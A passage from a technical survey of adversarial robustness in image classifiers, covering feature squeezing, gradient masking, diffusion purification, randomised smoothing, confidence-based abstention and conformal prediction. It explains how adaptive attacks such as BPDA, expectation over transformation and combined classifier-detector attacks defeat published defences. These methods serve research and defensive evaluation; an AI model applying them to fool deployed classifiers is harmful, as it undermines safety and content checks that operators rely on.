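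The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. Wang and colleagues, whose 2023 network reached 70.69% robust accuracy, set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch and kept the version that did best. Softer labels, such as 90% "cat" instead of 100%, also help. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work that links hard labels to this overfitting, and in Wu and colleagues' tests, moderate softening raised robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%.

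More data appears to be the stronger remedy. With 50 million synthetic images, Wu and colleagues used the last version of the model instead of monitoring for the best one, and still gained from longer training. Their smaller transformer went from 71.31% to 72.52% when they tripled the number of epochs. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting share a cause, the network's tendency to memorise particular training patterns, which would explain why a larger supply of varied images helps. Operators who have only a few thousand labelled examples and no good image generator should expect robust overfitting, and need to hold out some data to test the model against attacks during training.

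## Changing the input before it is classified

Adversarial training requires changing the model, which some operators cannot do because they rent the classifier or cannot afford to retrain a large one. They can still alter each image before the classifier receives it. Rounding the colours or blurring the image may disrupt an adversarial perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. These transformations work with any classifier and mostly take little compute, but nearly all of them lost most of their apparent robustness once attackers took them into account.

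### What each transformation removes

Reducing the number of colour levels in an image removes some small changes and enlarges others. An ordinary image has 256 levels for each colour value, and keeping only four bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. Values of 100 and 108 both round to 102, so a change of 8 from 100 disappears. But 107 rounds to 102 and 115 rounds to 119, so a change of 8 from 107 grows to 17.

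Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated extreme values. If nine neighbouring pixels have the values 40 to 48, the median is 44. If an attacker changes the 44 to 255, the median rises only to 45. The method therefore works well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, which rounding the colours does little to stop. A related method, non-local means, replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from elsewhere in the image.

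JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. People barely notice the loss, and some adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail. Random resizing mainly makes the input unpredictable. In one version, the defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame padded with zeros. That gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

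Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured several transformations on CIFAR-10 against 11 static attacks, each run on 100 images.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| 5 bits per colour | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| 4 bits per colour | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 53.00% |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 pixels | 89.29% | 77.27% |

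The transformations that recover more attacked images also tend to damage more legitimate ones. Xu and colleagues advise against using any of them as the only defence, and give an example of how an attacker could exploit one. If the defence turns every pixel black or white at a cutoff of 0.5, the attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey to a person, but the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker has chosen.

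### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues instead used the transformations, which they call squeezers, to detect attacks. A legitimate photograph should get much the same answer before and after squeezing, whereas an adversarial one often should not. The detector works as follows:

1. It classifies the original image and records the probability of each class.
2. It makes several squeezed copies and classifies each of them.
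3. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's class probabilities and the original's. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. It takes the largest total and flags the image if this exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model gives an image a 95% probability of being a dog and 5% of being a cat, but gives the smoothed copy 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.75, so the score is 1.5. A legitimate photograph that goes from 97% cat and 3% dog to 90% and 10% scores 0.14. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector used 5-bit colour, median smoothing and non-local means, with a threshold of 1.1402, so it would flag the first image and accept the second. Half the score is the share of probability that moved between classes, so squeezing must move at least 57% of it to trigger the detector.

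The detector's threshold was set using only legitimate images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. The threshold therefore does not depend on which attacks the developer happened to collect. The detector needs no training, but it runs the classifier four times on each image instead of once.

An early version did remarkably well. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, quote its accuracy as 99.74% on a test set with equal numbers of legitimate and adversarial images, where the attackers were static. The figure is probably for MNIST, because the final version did much less well on colour photographs:

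| Dataset | Successful static attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

On CIFAR-10 the detector did worse than its average against two attacks that are among the oldest and simplest. It caught only 20.8% of successful attacks by the fast gradient sign method and 55% by its multi-step version, a close relative of PGD. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers work poorly here because these attacks make larger changes than newer ones, which look for the smallest change that works.

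A balanced test set also differs from real traffic. If one upload in a thousand is an attack, a detector with the CIFAR-10 figures would flag about 845 of the 1,000 attacks in a million uploads, along with roughly 49,000 legitimate images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be attacks.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a successful adaptive attack, and He and colleagues defeated the detector with one. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks can get past the combined detector when their strength settings are increased.

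### Gradient masking

Rounding also hinders the attacker in a way that has little to do with robustness. The rounded value of a colour stays constant as the original value rises, then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A standard PGD attack that differentiates through the rounding therefore gets a gradient of zero and makes no progress. This is called gradient masking. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and the attacker only needs another way to find them.

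In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's inventors had set. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

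They describe three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients:

- An operation such as rounding has no useful slope, or a numerical fault makes the computed slope wrong.
- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next.
- The defence repeats a computation many times, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control on its way back through the repetitions.

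Several of the seven changed the input before classification:

| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy reported by its inventors | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, with a retrained model | 80% | 30% |
| Pixel deletion or image quilting | Deletes pixels and restores them, or rebuilds the image from patches of clean ones | Over 60% | 0% |
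| Random resizing and padding | Changes size and position at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model considers more likely | 46% | 9% |

In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, robust accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial inputs made on a different model, so the white-box attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, random sampling finds adversarial inputs that PGD misses, a much larger perturbation budget doesn't help the attacker, or some attacks fail even with no limit on the perturbation.

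### Two ways around a masked gradient

An attacker can get past a preprocessing step that has no useful gradient by running the real defence forwards and replacing that step with a smoother function only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Most preprocessing is meant to return an image similar to the one it received, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed version and applies that gradient to the untransformed image. Each update is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many updates. This was enough to defeat colour rounding and JPEG compression.

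Rounding colour values protects against an attacker who does not know where the rounding boundaries are, but an attacker who does know loses almost nothing against a classifier that behaves like a weighted sum. With 16 colour levels, 17 values round to each level, and a push of 8 moves 8 of those 17 across the boundary to the next level. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore change about 47% of the colour values after rounding, each by 17 steps. The average change is 8/17 × 17 = 8, the same as without rounding.

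Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against defences that transform the input at random. At each step, the attacker draws several random versions of the transformation, computes a gradient through each and moves the image in the direction of the average gradient. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and it produces images that fool the classifier under most of the random choices.

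Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defence, tested it against an attack designed for a small fixed set of sizes and positions. They dismissed an attack covering many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled the combinations at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

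Simple transformations remain vulnerable to attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests a software agent that shops on web pages containing altered images. With JPEG compression, the agent was 40.0% accurate against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% accurate against one who did. With random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so these figures are imprecise, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

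### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. Starting from pure noise, it produces a new image. Starting from a noisy photograph, it produces a clean-looking version of that photograph. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this to clean adversarial images, and called the method DiffPure. It first mixes the image with random noise:

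x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" (Nie et al., 2022) adds noise to the input, runs a diffusion model's denoising steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 it adds noise for a tenth of the full schedule, at which point α, the fraction of the original signal's variance that remains, is about 0.9. The noise has a standard deviation of around 40 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, five times the usual L∞ budget, so it should mask the perturbation while leaving the object recognizable to a person. More noise removes larger perturbations but also erases more of the image's content, so accuracy on clean images falls steadily as the noise increases.

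Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of legitimate ones. The result applies to whole populations of images, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular purified image correctly.

Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure isn't tied to one kind of perturbation, because its diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples. In one comparison, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0% robust accuracy under L∞ attacks, 19.2% under L2 attacks and 4.8% under attacks that bend the image slightly. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. At the time, the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy.

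The figures for DiffPure are only as reliable as the gradients used to attack it. A proper attack has to differentiate through every denoising step, which takes a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids storing the intermediate steps by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. They tested only 512 images because even this method took a lot of computation.

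In one experiment, they replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic equivalent. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness helps the defence, but in hindsight, robust accuracy may also have fallen because randomness had been weakening the attack.

### Claimed and re-measured robustness

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors in the adjoint method had misled the attack on DiffPure. They computed gradients directly through the defence, or through a version with fewer denoising steps when memory ran out, and ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 random draws at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this kind of attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the better gradients.

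The re-measured figures for DiffPure and three similar defences follow. All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Earlier figure | Re-measured | Source of the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 45.83% | *ADBM* |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| ADP, which also removes noise step by step | 66.91% | 33.48% | Lee and Kim |
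| DISCO, which repairs images without diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% | Lee and Kim |

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, argues that Lee and Kim's attack was still incomplete because it did not compute the full gradient. But the two results for DiffPure are only a percentage point apart, so a figure in the mid-forties is fairly credible for an attacker who averages over the randomness. That is about the same as Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network and well below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench's April list.

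DiffPure's result for L2 attacks held up much better. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% at a budget of 0.5, close to the 78.58% Nie and colleagues reported for the same type of network. In practice, though, this budget is much smaller than 8/255 in L∞.

How much of the remaining 46% is real depends on how the evaluator treats the random noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) found that the usual explanation of purification is wrong, because DiffPure does not bring an attacked image back towards the original. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. The random noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between nearby input images.

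When they held the noise fixed, purification shrank the spread of those nearby images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. They attribute the real gain in robustness to this compression, and the rest of the apparent gain to gradient masking that averaging does not fully remove. They cite a test in which an attacker who knows the noise in advance reduces DiffPure to 16.8%.

A deployed service can draw fresh noise for every submission, so the 16.8% figure understates how well the defence works against an attacker with one attempt. It is more informative about an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the classifier on 30% of random draws, the chance that at least one of five submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

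Later tests are less directly comparable, but they support the same conclusion. *Keep It Real* (2025) includes an attack on a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps. After 100 PGD steps at 8/255, its estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images that had been classified correctly at the start. The purifier itself may have caused some of the failures, because it occasionally ruins unattacked images.

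*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, broad changes that a denoiser tends not to remove. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of using the standard L∞ budget, so the 0.0% isn't comparable with the 70.64%. *TARO*'s own purifier scores 90.10% on the same test. Its developers measured that figure themselves, using an attack designed for earlier purifiers, and it needs the same independent testing that DiffPure received.

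Evaluators still often use weaker attacks because the strong ones need so much computation. The attack in *Keep It Real* ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA, computing gradients as if the whole purifier left its input unchanged, because full gradients would take too much computation. Its attack does average over the randomness and include the detector.

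Lee and Kim found that BPDA left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy, 35 points higher than a better attack did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a good explanation. JPEG compression and smoothing filters return nearly the same image, so BPDA's approximation is close, whereas a diffusion model changes even clean images substantially. AutoAttack is not a safe substitute either, since it left DiffPure at 63.60% even with Lee and Kim's improved gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of such standard attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory those gradients require, and randomness.

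Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't become more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right about white-box robustness, though a slower attack may still give an operator some protection against attackers with little money. Running the defence also takes the operator time, and Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. They add that it cannot defend against changes to an image's colours.

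### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but its guarantee is proved, so it doesn't depend on which attacks have been tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The operator makes many copies of the input, adds separate random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common class.

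Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the winning class for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 distance below R can then change the winner, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

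The formula comes from the worst case for a perturbation of length r, which shifts every noisy copy of the input by r. The shift reduces the winner's lead most when the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to it. The winner's position on the bell curve then falls by r/σ, and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. In the example, they meet when 1.28 − r/0.5 = −1.28 + r/0.5, which again gives r = 0.64.

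The proof covers every attack within the radius, including attacks by people who know the defence and attacks nobody has invented yet. It guarantees only that a small perturbation can't change the winning class, not that the class is correct.

The operator has to estimate pA from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to certify a radius, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. At σ = 0.5 and the same chance of error, the operator can certify a radius of only 0.75 from 100 unanimous votes, 1.23 from 1,000 and 1.91 from 100,000. An operator who wants only the majority answer, without a certificate, can use far fewer copies.

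A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the full colour range, so developers usually have to train the classifier on noisy images or remove the noise before classification.

The radii are also small compared with the usual L∞ budgets. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images as both correct and stable within an L2 distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and others raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by denoising the copies with a diffusion model before classifying them. But changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one step out of 255 gives an L2 distance of 1.52, three times the certified radius.

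On CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to about 2.9 steps to every value at once. Covering the full L∞ budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5 the winning class would then need about 99.975% of the votes.

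## Confidence thresholds and refusing to answer

Most classifiers answer every input, even when two classes have almost equal scores. An operator can instead let the system refuse such inputs, then pass them to a person, ask for another photograph or block the upload. Refusing prevents many ordinary mistakes and some weak attacks. It helps much less against attackers who know when the system refuses, and some attackers only want the system to refuse.

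### Softmax confidence

A neural network first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For class i out of K:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

If a network with three classes scores a photograph 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for deer, the probability of cat is 84%. Doubling the scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises it to 98% without changing the order of the classes.

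The model's confidence is its highest probability, and the usual rule is to answer only if this exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.9, the system refuses to classify the first photograph but classifies the second. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces such rules back to 1970 and lists other measures of confidence, such as the largest raw score or the distance to known training examples.

### Coverage and error

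Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Raising the threshold τ lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. For example, a hypothetical classifier gets 500 of 10,000 inputs wrong, an error rate of 5%. A threshold that refuses 800 inputs, including 350 of the misclassified ones, leaves 150 errors in 9,200 answers, an error rate of about 1.6% at 92% coverage. It also withholds 450 correct answers.

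Making a threshold stricter usually removes fewer errors per additional refusal. Suppose one threshold refuses 800 inputs, including 350 errors, and a stricter one refuses 2,000, including 430 errors. The stricter threshold lowers the error rate to 0.9%, but its 1,200 extra refusals remove only 80 more errors.

Operators can fix the coverage and minimise the error rate, or fix the error rate and maximise the coverage (*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, 2025). *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that sets the softmax threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level with high probability. The guarantee has to allow for chance variation in the test sample. If the operator had fixed the threshold τ in advance and then seen 150 errors in 9,200 answers, a rate of 1.63%, the true rate could plausibly be as high as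 1.85%.

Penalties for wrong answers and refusals can also determine the threshold τ. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of c, an answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p. Refusing is better when 1 − p is greater than c, so τ should be 1 − c. *ATRO* (2020) notes that with two classes, refusing never lowers the average penalty if c is at least 0.5, because a random guess has an average penalty of only 0.5. If c is 0, the system can refuse everything without penalty.

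### Calibration on ordinary data

This calculation works only if p is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. If only 820 of 1,000 answers given with about 90% confidence are right, the model is overconfident by 8 percentage points. A threshold can still work well on such a model if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, but the developer has to set τ from measured errors instead of calculating it from the probabilities.

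Developers measure calibration as an average over held-out examples that resemble the inputs they expect. That average doesn't show how reliable the model's confidence is on an input that somebody has picked or built because the model gets it wrong. With the 820 right and 180 wrong answers, an attacker only needs to produce more inputs like those behind the 180 wrong ones.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go further

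Attacks that look for the smallest change needed to cause a misclassification stop when the wrong class scores barely higher than the right one, so the classifier's confidence is low. A confidence threshold therefore rejects many of these inputs, just as it rejects ordinary low-confidence mistakes.

An attacker can easily make the classifier more confident in the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked detectors with a method in which a setting κ determines how far the wrong class's raw score must lead the runner-up's. At κ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the two scores are equal. At κ = 5 the wrong class is at least e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as any other. With ten classes, its probability is then at least 94%, so the input passes a threshold of 0.9. If attackers add 100 such images to the 10,000 in the invented example, the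 threshold stops none of them.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested a confidence threshold on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, setting it to refuse at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classified correctly. With an L∞ budget of 0.03, their attacks made the network give a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the threshold on every test image.

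A confidence threshold helps an adversarially trained network a little. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, added a threshold to a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. The network refused 13.0% of unaltered images, and excluding those refusals raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 84.84% to 90.55%. Against adaptive attacks at 8/255, robust accuracy rose only from 47.6% to 50.0%, even though refusing an attacked image counted as a success. The threshold cut the error rate by more than a third on unaltered images but by less than a twentieth under attack.

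### Ten separate detectors

An operator can also add a separate test for adversarial inputs without changing the classifier. Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors from seven papers. Some were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. Others compared statistics of the image, or of the classifier's internal signals, with those of legitimate images. Two blurred the image or made random changes to the network, then checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same.

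The researchers tried static attacks first and then attacked the classifier and detector together. For a detector network, they combined the two into one classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. The score for this class was (D + 1) times the highest ordinary score, where D is the detector's output and is positive when it flags the image. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.3, the extra class scores 13 and the image counts as detected. If D is −0.3, the extra class scores 7 and the image is not detected. An existing attack could then search for an image that the combined classifier puts in a chosen wrong class, which also evades the detector.

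The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the average L2 distance between the original and the altered image, first for the undefended classifier and then for the defended one.

| Detector | Static attacks caught | Change the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05, then 2.26 |
| A separate detector network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05, then 2.31 |
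| A detector on the classifier's internal signals, CIFAR-10 | 81%, at a 28% false positive rate | 0.169, then 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images of the same class, MNIST | Detected, no rate given | 2.05, then 3.81 |
| Random changes to the network, MNIST | 75% | 2.05, then 3.68 |

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. On CIFAR-10 the altered images still looked identical to the originals. One detector relied on the border pixels of legitimate MNIST digits almost always being exactly zero. Attacks usually changed those pixels, but an attacker could avoid detection by leaving them unchanged. The similarity test failed on CIFAR-10 even against a static attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs.

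Random changes to the network held up best. The detector ran the classifier 30 times, with different internal signals switched off at random each time, and flagged images on which the answers varied. The researchers' first adaptive attack failed and would have left the detector looking fairly strong, since it still caught 60% of the images. They then attacked many random versions of the network at once, which raised their success rate to 98%. On CIFAR-10, this required changes to the images that were about five times larger, though still too small to see.

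Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a 1% false positive rate. The extra-class and separate-network designs had to flag 40% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of static attacks. Warren He and colleagues later evaded a combination of three of the detectors Carlini and Wagner had tested.

### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

Detecting an adversarial input does not require working out its original label, but this gives detection only a limited advantage over correct classification. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that any detector that works at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that works at distance ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to run.

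Suppose the budget is 8 colour steps and the detector is robust on a photograph of a cat. It accepts the original as a cat, and for every version within 8 steps it either answers "cat" or refuses. The new classifier receives a version that an attacker has altered by up to 4 steps, and does the following:

1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
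2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within 4 steps of the one it received until it finds one that the detector accepts. It returns the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph lies within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Any image that the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the detector must label it "cat". The classifier therefore labels every version within 4 steps correctly. An exhaustive search is infeasible, however, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, which makes up to about 10^2931 images.

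Conversely, a classifier that is robust at 4 steps can be turned into a detector that is robust at 8. The operator refuses any image that has a differently classified neighbour within 4 steps. Suppose an attacked image 8 steps from the original gets a wrong label. The image halfway between them is within 4 steps of both, and the classifier labels it correctly because it is robust at that distance from the original. The attacked image therefore has a differently classified neighbour, and the operator refuses it. This detector refuses more legitimate images, since it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

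Tramèr used the result to check published claims for 14 detectors. A detector's robust accuracy at ε should not greatly exceed that of the best known classifiers at ε/2, but the claims for 12 of the detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, whereas the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Another was reported to work on MNIST at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class.

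The argument's weak point is that the constructed classifier is slow. A classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust, which would make the detectors' claims less surprising. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows. He points out that the construction needs no extra training data, and that data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. That seems a good reason to suspect the claims, though it doesn't prove any particular one false. Most of the detectors with suspicious claims had been tested only against static attacks.

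The reduction still allows a detector to withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so a detector with 79% at 8/255 would have been plausible. Methods with provable guarantees show about this gap, with a classifier reaching 39% at 4/255 and a detector 37% at 8/255. The reduction does not cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs. It also concerns worst-case attacks, so a detector may still stop attackers who have little skill or few attempts.

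A claim below the 79% ceiling can still be false. *The Odds Are Odd* claimed at least 66% at 8/255, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

### Training the model to be unsure

Adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct class for every perturbation within the budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that the network may be equally confident in a wrong class beyond the budget. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become less sure as the input moves away from a training image in the direction of an attack. Ideally, the network remains unsure further out, so a confidence threshold can also catch attacks that were not part of training.

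Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images. For the other half, the developer runs PGD to find the change that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The target for the altered image is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ:

λ = (1 − size of the change / ε)^10

A change of one tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35, so with ten classes the target for the correct class is about 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 10% for every class.

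Stutz and colleagues show that this helps accuracy in an artificial problem where two points exactly ε apart belong to different classes. Adversarial training pushes the classifier to be confident in both labels at the same input, so it misclassifies the rarer point, while CCAT can classify both correctly.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained with L∞ changes of up to 0.03, then tested against other attacks as well as this one. The table gives the error rate among accepted images, with the confidence threshold set to keep 99% of correct answers on unaltered images.

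| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ 0.03 | L∞ 0.06 | L2 2 | L1 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| TRADES, larger network | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% |
| CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

CCAT kept its accuracy on unaltered images and did much better than the others under L2 and L1 attacks. It did slightly worse than adversarial training under the attack used in training.

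Stutz and colleagues concluded, however, that CCAT is harder to attack than an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they ran 84 attacks from different starting points. The best one produced an error rate of 23.6% against CCAT, but taking the best attack for each image raised this to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The wide gap for CCAT also suggests that no single attack reliably found the worst inputs, and a better attack might find more.

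Chen and colleagues found one. They also maximised confidence in a wrong class, but tried several step sizes on each image. They trained their own CCAT models and measured robust accuracy, again counting refusals to classify attacked images as successes.

| Dataset and budget | Attack based on Stutz and colleagues | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
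| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The two teams measured robustness slightly differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The CIFAR-10 result at the larger budget is not very surprising, since Stutz and colleagues' own full set of attacks had already produced a 92.4% error rate there. CCAT lost most on SVHN. These tests used only L∞ attacks, so they don't establish whether CCAT keeps its advantage under L2 and L1 attacks.

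*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) offers one explanation for the weakness. CCAT adjusts the probability of the true class during training, but at test time the threshold applies to the class with the highest probability, which may be wrong. The paper proposes training a second output to estimate the probability of the true class. Under Chen and colleagues' attacks, this method reached 48.8% on CIFAR-10, no better than a plain threshold on an adversarially trained network.

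### Refusing inputs near the boundary

A classifier can also refuse inputs that lie close to a boundary between classes, however confident it is. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, used this as a baseline with an adversarially trained classifier. Chen and colleagues turned it into a defence that resembles Tramèr's slow detector. For each input, the defence takes ten PGD steps to look for a nearby image that the network classifies differently, and refuses if it finds one. The search changes each colour value by at most 1.4 on a 0–255 scale, because with a wider search the defence would refuse too many legitimate images.

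With the same PGD-trained network, this check reached 56.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold. It also refused fewer unaltered images, 9.6% instead of 13.0%. These figures come from the check's inventors, although they designed attacks specifically to defeat it. The check requires about ten extra rounds of computation per image.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off with ordinary performance whichever algorithm selects the region in which the classifier refuses. Recent methods try to build the choice of when to refuse into training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) minimises the error among accepted inputs under attack while holding coverage at a target. Its network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and training penalises any difference between the evidence for an image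 and for its attacked version, with the aim of stabilising both the label and the decision to refuse.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose an operator wants this to happen at least 90% of the time and has 999 labelled images that the model has not seen:

1. For each image, the operator records the probability that the model gives the correct class.
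2. The operator ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 900th as the cutoff, say 0.08.
3. For a new image, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 images, the probability the model gives its correct class is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top 900 at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. An image that the model scores as 70% cat and 22% dog would get the set {cat, dog}. An operator might let the classifier answer only when the set has one member.

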